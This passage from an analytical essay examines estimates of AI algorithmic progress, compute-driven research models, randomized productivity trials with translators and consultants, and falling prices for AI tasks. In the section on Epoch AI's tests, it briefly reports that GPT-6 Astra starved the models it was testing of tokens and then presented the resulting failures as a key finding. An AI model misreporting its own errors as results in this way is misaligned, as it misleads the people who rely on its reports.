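One such analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gave a range of 16x to 60x a year. It used scores from an index of ten benchmarks and repeated the calculation at different capability levels. The median slope was 16x. An average using weights the analyst chose by judgement was 57x, which the analyst rounded up to 60x.

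The individual slopes varied from 2x to 30,000x a year, and the largest came from a line through six models released within seven months. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would imply 5^12-fold, or about 240 million-fold, progress a year. The two companies already used different methods, but the calculation treats that difference as one month of progress.

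The median is much less sensitive to such cases. Removing two models with unusually large training runs, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, cut the weighted average from 57x to 44x but left the median at 16x. Ho and colleagues got a median of about 10x with a similar method, with individual results from 2x to 400x.

Even a precise figure for catch-up would not give the rate of progress at the frontier. A developer that is catching up can distil a better model and already knows that the goal is achievable. Newer models may also use more compute for each answer in place of some training compute, or their developers may have trained them harder for the benchmarks. All of these reduce the training compute needed to reach an old score, but they help the leading company much less in reaching a new one.

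Catch-up progress indicates how soon smaller companies will be able to train a model with a dangerous ability that only the leaders have now. Frontier progress indicates how far the leaders would advance if their training compute stopped growing. The rate of catch-up progress could be 16x even if the rate of frontier progress is much lower.

Comparing two models trained with about the same compute gives a lower figure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier and scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores to estimate algorithmic progress at 2x to 5x a year.

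### Controlled training runs

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by training models with and without a particular innovation, an experiment called an ablation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for many of the changes made to language models since 2012. They removed or replaced one component of a small modern model at a time and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error. If a model needs twice the compute without an innovation, that innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of 2x.

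Most of the individual gains were below 2x, and they overlapped. Multiplying them together would give a total gain of 21.7x, but a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9x as efficient as the old baseline. Adding published estimates for improvements that the experiments left out, such as better datasets, brings the total to about 76x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 22,000x that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

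Most of the missing gain may come from innovations that help more in larger training runs. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which processes text one step at a time. Nearly all current models use the Transformer, which can process the words of a passage in parallel during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29x at a higher one.

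This happens because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. If the error of each design follows a power law in compute, with exponents *a* for the old design and *a*′ for the new one, then

efficiency gain ∝ (compute)^(*a*′/*a* − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents *a* and *a*′ are equal, but if *a*′ is 25% larger than *a*, the gain grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute. The smaller improvements to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

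Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer increases efficiency 352x. Rebalancing compute between model size and training data multiplies that gain by another 3.7x. Until 2022, developers following the standard advice put too much of their extra compute into larger models and too little into training data, and the resulting inefficiency grew with the size of training runs. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

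The remaining gap between 3,360x and 22,000x is much smaller as an annual rate. Over eleven years, the two totals correspond to about 2.1x and 2.5x a year.

The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the measured curves by about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two large changes still accounted for most of the total when they tested errors of up to 25% in the difference between exponents. They say more careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

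Gains that depend on scale make algorithmic progress harder to define. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern Transformers that use the same methods but are trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A statistical study that starts from 2012 could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress over a decade even if nobody invented a new method after the first few years.

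*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum essay, uses this result to argue that most published rates are misleading. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed that the overall rate is about 4x a year. The essay's author suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, only for slow connections between them to reduce the speed it gets from 60% to 40% of their potential. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company calls that a 1.5x algorithmic improvement and also counts the new chips at full value, it has counted the same gain twice. The author has no experience of training language models and is guessing that Anthropic counts this way.

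The essay also checks its argument against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay attributes this 600-fold fall to 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x better use of the hardware and 8x better data. This split is a guess, though the factors multiply to the right total. Even if everything except cheaper hardware counts as algorithmic progress, that progress is only about 1.9x a year. This fits the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that progress has been slow for small models.

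Data may be the largest gap in the controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, but they cite a study in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. That study claimed a 10x efficiency gain for its own new dataset. Epoch AI thinks better data probably accounts for most of the recent gains, partly because capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. If GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, better data and more reinforcement learning could explain the improvement between them, but scale-dependent algorithms can't.

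### When compute pays for algorithms

All of these methods treat algorithmic progress as something that happens alongside the growth of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker instead assume that compute causes it, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. They begin with METR's time horizon, *H*, and assume that it depends on effective compute:

*H* = *G*(*A* × *F*)

*F* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *G* is an unknown function. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to a standard economic model of research:

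d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *X*^*λ*

*X* is the compute the company uses for experiments. The exponent *λ* determines how much research speeds up when the company runs more experiments, and a positive *β* means that each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *X*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. So, writing *g* with a subscript for the growth rate of each quantity,

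*g*_A = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*_X

If *G* is a power law with exponent *γ*, the growth rate of the time horizon is *γ*(*g*_F + *g*_A). Assuming that training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, this becomes

*g*_H = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. At recent growth rates, most of this adjustment would happen within months.

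Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *G* is a power law using two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in log time horizon within the groups, and about 95% once they adjusted for the balance between model size and data. Most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the slope seemed to flatten slightly for the largest models.

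The estimated exponent *γ* is 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. This exponent can be used to make another estimate of algorithmic progress. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3x a year, which would require effective compute to grow about 14x a year. If training compute grew roughly 4x a year, algorithms contributed the remaining factor of about 3.5x. Whitfill and colleagues also get 3.5x from their full calculation, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x.

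The time horizon has since grown faster, doubling about every four months. With that doubling time and compute growth of 5x, the same formula gives almost 20x a year. This could reflect a real acceleration in algorithms and data, or reinforcement learning that the compute figures leave out. The exponent might also be higher for reasoning models than for the older families used to estimate it.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, as reported in the press, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, a model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the returns to compute diminish as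 the larger models suggest, week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

These dates are based on the old seven-month doubling time, so they are probably too late. The relationship between compute growth and progress is more useful than the dates, but there is little direct evidence for it. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates will have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The straight lines within model families are evidence that training compute improves capability, but not that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the assumption that makes the projected effect of a slowdown so large.

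Research also needs people. Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, assuming that OpenAI's workforce would keep growing at 1.6x a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. A greater uncertainty is whether AI systems could do the research themselves. The main model assumes that extra labour, human or artificial, does not speed up research, which rules out rapid AI self-improvement without more computers.

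### Two meanings of "compute-driven"

If developing better algorithms takes compute, the share of progress due to compute depends on what one imagines holding fixed. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With that value, larger training runs would directly account for 1/1.95, or 51%, of the growth in the time horizon in their main model. The other 49% would come from better algorithms, which were produced by experiments that used a growing supply of compute.

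If a company stopped increasing the size of its final training runs but kept expanding its experiments, its AI models would continue to improve at about half the previous rate. If it stopped expanding both, improvement would gradually stop. An analyst could fairly describe progress in this model as 51% compute-driven, based on the direct contribution of larger training runs, or 100% compute-driven, based on what would be lost without any growth in compute.

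Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's total research compute, including experiments, grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. Some of that compute probably helped to find the methods that made a smaller training run sufficient for GPT-5, so the smaller run does not by itself show that algorithms had taken over from compute.

Scale-dependent innovations add a further difficulty because there is no unique way to divide their benefits between compute and algorithms. The Transformer improved compute efficiency by about 8x in small experiments, but by hundreds of times at the scale of 2023. For the same models, the algorithm gets credit for the smaller gain if we count the switch to Transformers before the growth in compute, and for the larger gain if we count it afterward.

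The total effect of compute matters more than its direct share when forecasting what happens if chips become scarce. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024. Frontier training compute can't keep growing at 5x a year indefinitely unless training runs use an ever larger share of those chips or use them for longer. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to seven months if growth in both training and experimental compute slowed from 5x to 2.5x a year.

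## Trials with professional workers

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what a model can do by itself. Most professionals use AI for only part of their work, so a model that scores higher may not help them finish sooner. Customer data can't show whether it does, because customers choose their models. If the most experienced consultants pay for the best model while others use a free one, the first group will probably work faster even if the paid model is no more helpful.

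A randomised trial avoids this by assigning models to workers at random. The researcher provides the models for free and everyone starts at once, so neither prices nor slow adoption by firms affects the results. The researcher also times the work, which is more reliable than surveying programmers about how much AI speeds them up.

A randomized trial can show that one model helps more than another, but not why, because compute and methods still vary together across models.

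### The first trial

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, applied this method to 300 professional translators. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They translated the first text without AI, as a test of skill, and the other five either with one of 13 language models or without AI. Three experienced translators graded the work out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for each translation with an average grade of at least six.

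A translation took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. The time saving was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on the first text and 4.9% for those who had been fast, so a trial with only fast translators would have shown a much smaller effect.

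These figures probably include some benefit from better methods, since the comparison was by compute alone.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

The second trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online research platform Prolific. Screening removed about 90% of applicants. Each participant did one of three tasks from their profession, either with one of 13 models or without AI. One task for managers was to rewrite a junior analyst's faulty report on Greece using two long IMF documents. One task for data analysts was to judge which of four website designs had performed best in a test. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an expert rated the work at least five out of seven.

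Merali found that task time fell by about 8% for each year of progress in the models. The 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 15%, so the trial is evidence of some improvement but leaves its speed very uncertain.

AI helped less on agentic tasks, which involved several steps with outside tools, such as building a project timetable in a spreadsheet. It raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on these tasks and by $1.58 on the others. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by 4.8% on agentic tasks, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 10.7% on the others. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds changes the two rates to about 9.6% and 10.5%, so the evidence for slower progress on agentic work is weak. The chatbots handled only text and had limited access to tools, which could explain the smaller gains on agentic tasks.

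### Calculating the 56/44 split

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. The calculation uses two separate regressions. The first relates the logarithm of task time to the model's release date, and the slope is 0.0069 a month. The second relates it to training compute, and a tenfold increase reduces it by 0.0608. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among the models in the trial. So

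total yearly fall = 12 × 0.0069 = 0.083

fall due to compute = log₁₀(6.2) × 0.0608 = 0.048

remainder = 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

Compute's share is 0.048/0.083, or 58%, and the remainder is 42%, matching the paper's conclusion. Using the release-date slope without background adjustments, 0.0071, gives the 56% and 44% in its abstract.

A difference of two percentage points hardly matters here because the compute estimate has a standard error of 0.0593, almost as large as the estimate. Moving the estimate by one standard error changes compute's share to about 1% or about 115%. Among consultants, more compute was associated with slower work, but that result could easily be due to chance.

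Even this standard error is probably too small, because it is calculated as if the 316 workers were separate pieces of evidence about compute. They used only 13 models, about 24 workers per model. If one model happened to be unusually easy to use, all 24 of its users would be faster for a reason unrelated to its compute.

The paper does not list its compute estimates for individual models. Random errors in those estimates would flatten the slope and make compute look less important. Compute's share also depends on how fast compute grew, and would be 51% with Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year for frontier models.

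A more serious problem is that the two regressions cover different people. The compute regression includes only people who had AI. The release-date regression also includes people without AI, about a third of the sample, and treats them as if they used a model from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Part of the 8% may therefore be the one-off benefit of having any AI at all.

Suppose three equal groups do the same task. People without AI take 25 minutes, people using the first AI model take 20, and people using a model released a year later also take 20. If the group without AI counts as year zero and the first model as year one, a straight line through the three results shows task time falling by 11% a year, although the second model is no better than the first.

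On non-agentic tasks, grades rise by 0.38 points per year of model progress if people without AI are counted as month zero. Among people who had AI, grades do not rise with compute. Better methods could in principle produce this pattern, but the simpler explanation is that AI helped and the choice of model made little difference to the grade.

Merali calls the remainder of 0.035 algorithmic progress, while noting that it includes users' learning. It would also include any one-off benefit of having AI, which makes the share for algorithms too high. But the compute regression has no term for release date, so its estimate for compute includes some of the effect of better methods that came with more compute, which makes the share for algorithms too low. Nobody can tell from the published figures which error is larger. Repeating the release-date regression with only the people who had AI would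 remove the first error.

### Better models, same grades

Eleven of the models also did the non-agentic tasks alone. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.51 points to their grades, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People without AI averaged 3.5, while those with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so people with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone.

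Merali concludes that people lower the quality of a strong model's work towards their own standard. The workers may also have asked for less than a complete answer, or not recognised a good one. Lack of incentive is a less convincing explanation, since a grade of five would have doubled their pay. The translators' grades rose with compute, so the problem doesn't affect all work. In the work it does affect, capability can improve for years without visibly improving the quality of workers' output.

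### From task time to national productivity

Merali estimates that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The estimate uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × labour's share of costs × average cost saving

The first two numbers are 0.199 and 0.57. For the third, Merali starts from a finding that AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81.3%, assumes that task time keeps falling by 8% a year, and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade. Workers would then produce 2.75 times as much per hour as they would without AI (1.813/0.92⁵). That is a 175% boost, so the third number is 1.75, and 0.199 × 0.57 × 1.75 is about 20%.

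A 175% boost in output is a 64% cost saving, because someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the original time for each task. Using 64% instead of 175% as the saving lowers the national gain to about 7%.

The 81.3% is also doubtful. It comes from dividing the extra earnings by a baseline of $0.69 a minute, which is the constant in a regression, but people without AI earned an average of $0.98 a minute. A simple comparison with that average gives a rise of 50%.

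Average task time fell by much less, from 1,600 to about 1,499 seconds, or 6%, which could be due to chance. The two results are compatible because a few very fast workers greatly raise average earnings per minute. Two people who each take 25 minutes over a $15 task earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, the average time is still 25 minutes, but average earnings are $1.67 a minute. For a firm that pays by the hour, average time is the better guide to cost.

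| Benefit of AI at the start | Cost saving by year five | National productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 81% more output, with the boost used as the saving | 175% | 20% |
| 81% more output | 64% | 7% |
| 50% more output | 56% | 6% |
| 6% less average time | 38% | 4% |

All four rows depend on the uncertain 8% slope continuing and on firms using AI for every task exposed to it. The trial did not test the second assumption, because its comparison excluded adoption. Workers also may not turn the time they save into more output, as the gap between pull requests and software releases suggests.

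### Tests on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has instead given models its own staff's work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed picking tasks that people really do and regularly checking how well AI does them. The models failed all the tasks in this first attempt.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this to five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be content to automate the task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

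A model that scores 65% may be able to do less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much.

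Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November the successors to these two models also fell short of the standard for an employee, even though they led the ECI.

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a professional-work benchmark, at less than a third of the cost. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, a model can make real progress and score higher with every release and still produce work that an employer would send back.

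The tasks also differ from those in most benchmarks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. Epoch AI's staff, by contrast, have to find the relevant context themselves and judge what a colleague would want. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or learning from examples. In the blog review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi similarly writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted.

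The same difference helps explain why the best models outscored people in Merali's trial but fell short at Epoch AI. Merali's tasks came with a written brief and most of the necessary facts, and the models were compared with online participants who averaged half marks. Epoch AI compared the models with its own specialists on work the specialists do regularly.

Epoch AI's test has no random assignment and covers one small organisation, which sets the standard and judges the work. It doesn't measure how much time an employee would save by correcting a draft that scores 65%. The test can also get harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, average scores could stay near 65% while it automates more of the work.

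### Keeping up with the models

Randomised trials take time to recruit for, run and grade, and newer models come out in the meantime. The largest model in the translator trial was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 on the ECI. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 14 points a year, the difference is more than two and a half years of progress. Epoch AI's test has much less delay. Its results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, the day OpenAI launched the model.

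Short tasks limit how much improvement a trial can detect. In a 25-minute task, a worker might need eight minutes to read the brief, write a request and check the answer. Even a model that answered instantly and perfectly could then cut the time by only about two-thirds. As models approached that limit, each year's gain in time saved would shrink, and an analyst could mistake this for a slowdown in AI. Longer projects would leave more room for improvement, but they cost more to run and grade.

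Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. The consultants, analysts and managers rated their own ability to use AI tools at 3.56 out of 5, compared with 4.18 among the translators. Random assignment spreads skilled users evenly across the models, so the comparison between models is fair for those participants. But the comparison may understate what people would achieve after months of practice, or in a firm that had reorganised its work around the tools.

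A better trial of compute would assign workers to models of several sizes from one family. It would also need about 2,400 participants with AI, instead of 316, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Merali's, assuming the same spread of compute and the same variation between workers.

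## What prices reveal

Trials take months to run, but companies post their prices on the day they launch a model. Prices also give some evidence of algorithmic progress. If a task that cost a dollar last year costs ten cents now, someone may have found a way to do it with less computation. Alternatively, chips may have become cheaper, or the seller may have accepted less profit.

### Three reasons for a price to fall

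The price of a completed task, done to a fixed standard, is

price per task = cost of computing power × computing power used per task × markup

A fall in the price is therefore a product too:

fall in price = hardware improvement × gain in serving efficiency × fall in markup

Serving efficiency is how much work a company gets from a trained model per unit of computing power. Suppose the price of a task falls 8x in a year. If better hardware accounts for 1.5x and a lower markup for another 1.5x, the gain in serving efficiency is 8/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 3.6x.

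Outsiders calculate this figure as what remains after accounting for other factors, including the markup, so any error in the markup makes the figure wrong too. If the markup had fallen 3x, the figure would be only 1.8x. Hardware prices are fairly well known, but markups mostly aren't, although leaked accounts give some idea of margins at companies such as Anthropic.

The 3.6x figure is for running models, and part of it may be unrelated to training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) lists several sources of cheaper serving, including speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. Another is overtraining, or training a small model on far more data than would be economical if training were the only expense. Overtraining makes serving cheaper but training more expensive, so serving efficiency and training efficiency can move in opposite directions.

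Better training methods still affect the price, because they let a smaller model match an older, larger one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the approximation that serving cost is proportional to a model's parameter count, which grows with the square root of training compute. On that basis, if new methods cut the training compute needed for a capability by 9x, the model can be 3x smaller and 3x cheaper to run. A 3.6x drop in serving cost could come from a 13x gain in training efficiency, or from better serving software alone.

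### The price of a benchmark score

*The Price of Progress*, co-written by Gundlach, who also worked on the ablation experiments described earlier, estimates how fast the price of a given benchmark score has fallen. Its token prices come from archived copies, saved between April 2024 and November 2025, of the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI models. It uses the cheapest provider for each model and multiplies that provider's prices by the number of tokens the model used, taken from Epoch AI's benchmark records, to get the price of running the whole benchmark. The largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science.

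The regression is

log(benchmark price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × years

where logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). The coefficient *β*₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a fixed score. The main results use only frontier models, in the sense that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all frontier models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, hardware removed |
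|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 4.6x (2.2x to 9.6x) | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) | 4.7x (1.9x to 11.3x) | 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7x (0.7x to 32x) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The programming sample is so small that its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

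The open-weight column is meant to exclude markups. Anyone with the chips can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving it. The extra fall in price among all models, 1.15x a year on the science benchmark and 2.5x on the mathematics one, would then come from shrinking markups. But a token costs the same for science and mathematics questions, so a general fall in markups should have affected both benchmarks about equally. Closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics, or the samples may be too small to tell.

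To account for hardware, Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in cost. But the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite describes a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar. Using that figure would make the divisor 1.3 and leave about 3.5x, a small change compared with the intervals.

A larger error could come from measuring hardware by arithmetic alone, because serving a model also depends on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit computing capacity. If a similar gap existed earlier, a hardware figure based on arithmetic would be too low, and the remainder attributed to better algorithms would be too high.

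Restricting the analysis to frontier models matters even more. Across all open-weight models in the science sample, prices fell only 1.2x a year, before any adjustment for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap score on these benchmarks, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the roughly 3x figure applies to the best-value models and not to a typical model.

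*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress and gives half the weight to the 3.2x figure. It treats this figure's similarity to the pre-training rate as agreement between two measurements. That is doubtful because, under the square-root approximation, a 3x gain in training efficiency would by itself make serving only 1.7x cheaper. Something else must account for the rest of the fall in prices.

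### Paying by the token or by the task

An earlier Epoch AI study found much faster price declines. The price per token of models that matched GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40x a year, and across six benchmarks and various score levels the rate ranged from 9x to 900x a year. The fastest declines were recent, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

Most of the gap comes from the difference between price per token and price per task. Suppose a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens per task. The price per token has fallen 10x, but the price per task has fallen only 2x. Reasoning models made this common. Epoch AI explains that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs well. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute their lower figures to starting their data in April 2024, after what may have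 been an unusually fast early period, and to fitting their trends to nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

Newer models can also use fewer tokens to do the same task, a reduction that token prices don't reflect. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI post, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting needed 5 million for the same score.

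Epoch AI has since begun measuring the price of completing a task. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that by the middle of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or more than 80x a year.

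The price in the example fell much faster than average because prices fall fastest when a capability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives the rates from the Epoch AI report as 66% a quarter at first and 32% after two years. Those are about 75x and 5x a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a new capability may command a scarcity premium, which disappears as rivals catch up. In that case, much of the early fall is in markup. The later rate fits this explanation because it is close to the 4.6x that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models. The pattern would also fit engineers making the easiest savings first.

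A similar pattern appears when Gundlach and colleagues group models by score. Prices fell 31x a year in the highest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond and 1.7x in the lowest. In the group scoring 40% to 60%, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, which also suggests competition.

Emberson and Roodman's average therefore depends on how many of the scores they followed were new, and on the subject. Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter for the games and 50% to 52% for mathematics. Training specifically for well-known benchmarks would make costs appear to fall faster than they do for ordinary work. The comparisons with older technologies, such as electricity, use a longer AI series, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that all the data before 2023 in that series is extrapolated.

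### The best model costs more to run

Reaching any given score has become cheaper, but running the best model of the day has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a record score rose between 3x and 18x a year on their three benchmarks. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, reaching the record costs ten times more.

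Comparing score growth with and without benchmark price held fixed helps measure how much progress came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores for models on the price-performance frontier rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 at a fixed price. (Going from 50% to 73% is one logit.) About half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. On the mathematics benchmark, the rate fell only from 2.6 to 2.2. For the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for price made no difference, but this is weak evidence because the sample is small and prices and scores rose together.

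Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising bills mainly reflect longer tasks. By its estimate, frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that percentage hasn't risen as models improved. This is good evidence that cost won't soon stop firms from automating such work. Longer tasks don't explain the benchmark figures, though, because the questions on GPQA Diamond have stayed the same length.

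### The average price of the whole market

Tracking the lowest price for a given benchmark score ignores most of the models on sale. Statistical agencies want an average, and for software they usually track the price of the same product over time. This matched-model method works badly for AI because companies rarely reprice a model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a proprietary developer doing so. When a better model arrives at the old model's price, a matched-model index shows no change.

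A hedonic index adjusts for quality by estimating how much buyers normally pay for it. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one from posted prices and 64 benchmarks, using the regression

log(price) = *α* + *β* × capability + *δ*(month)

The month terms *δ* track the price at constant capability. In Zhu's main version, the median *β* is 0.56 per standard deviation of capability, so a model one standard deviation better would usually cost 75% more. If a company sells the better model at the old price, that counts as a 43% price cut in the index.

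From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's hedonic index of token prices fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The matched-model index fell by only 7% a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which groups models by price tier, reports that token prices halve every 1.1 years among economy models (a factor of 1.9 a year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (a factor of 1.6 a year).

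| Source | What the estimate follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | token price for reaching a given score | 9x to 900x |
| Emberson and Roodman | cheapest cost per question at a given score | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a benchmark, frontier models | 5x to 12x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, open-weight only, hardware removed | about 3x |
| Zhu | average token price at constant capability | 1.7x |
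| Zhu | token price of the same model over time | 1.1x |

Averaging explains much of the gap between Zhu's 1.7x and the higher figures. If one of ten equally good models becomes ten times cheaper and the rest stay the same price, the lowest price falls 10x, but the geometric average falls only 1.26x. Zhu gives every posted price the same weight, however few people pay it. In a check on 56 models in 2025, prices fell about 7x a year unweighted and about 22x a year when weighted by tokens sold. Those 56 models are a small part of the market, but the result suggests that buyers concentrated on the models whose quality-adjusted price was falling fastest.

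Zhu's figure is fragile in other ways. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total fall, and the index didn't fall in the last seven months. The figure also depends on the spacing of the capability scale, as does the slope of the ECI. Zhu removed six older benchmarks that seemed to work differently for newer models, possibly because the questions had leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the fall in price slowed to between 1.4x and 1.5x a year. In the main version, that slowdown is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

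Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The method estimates price changes within a block of consecutive months, moves the block forward and chains the results together. The answer changes sign with the length of the block:

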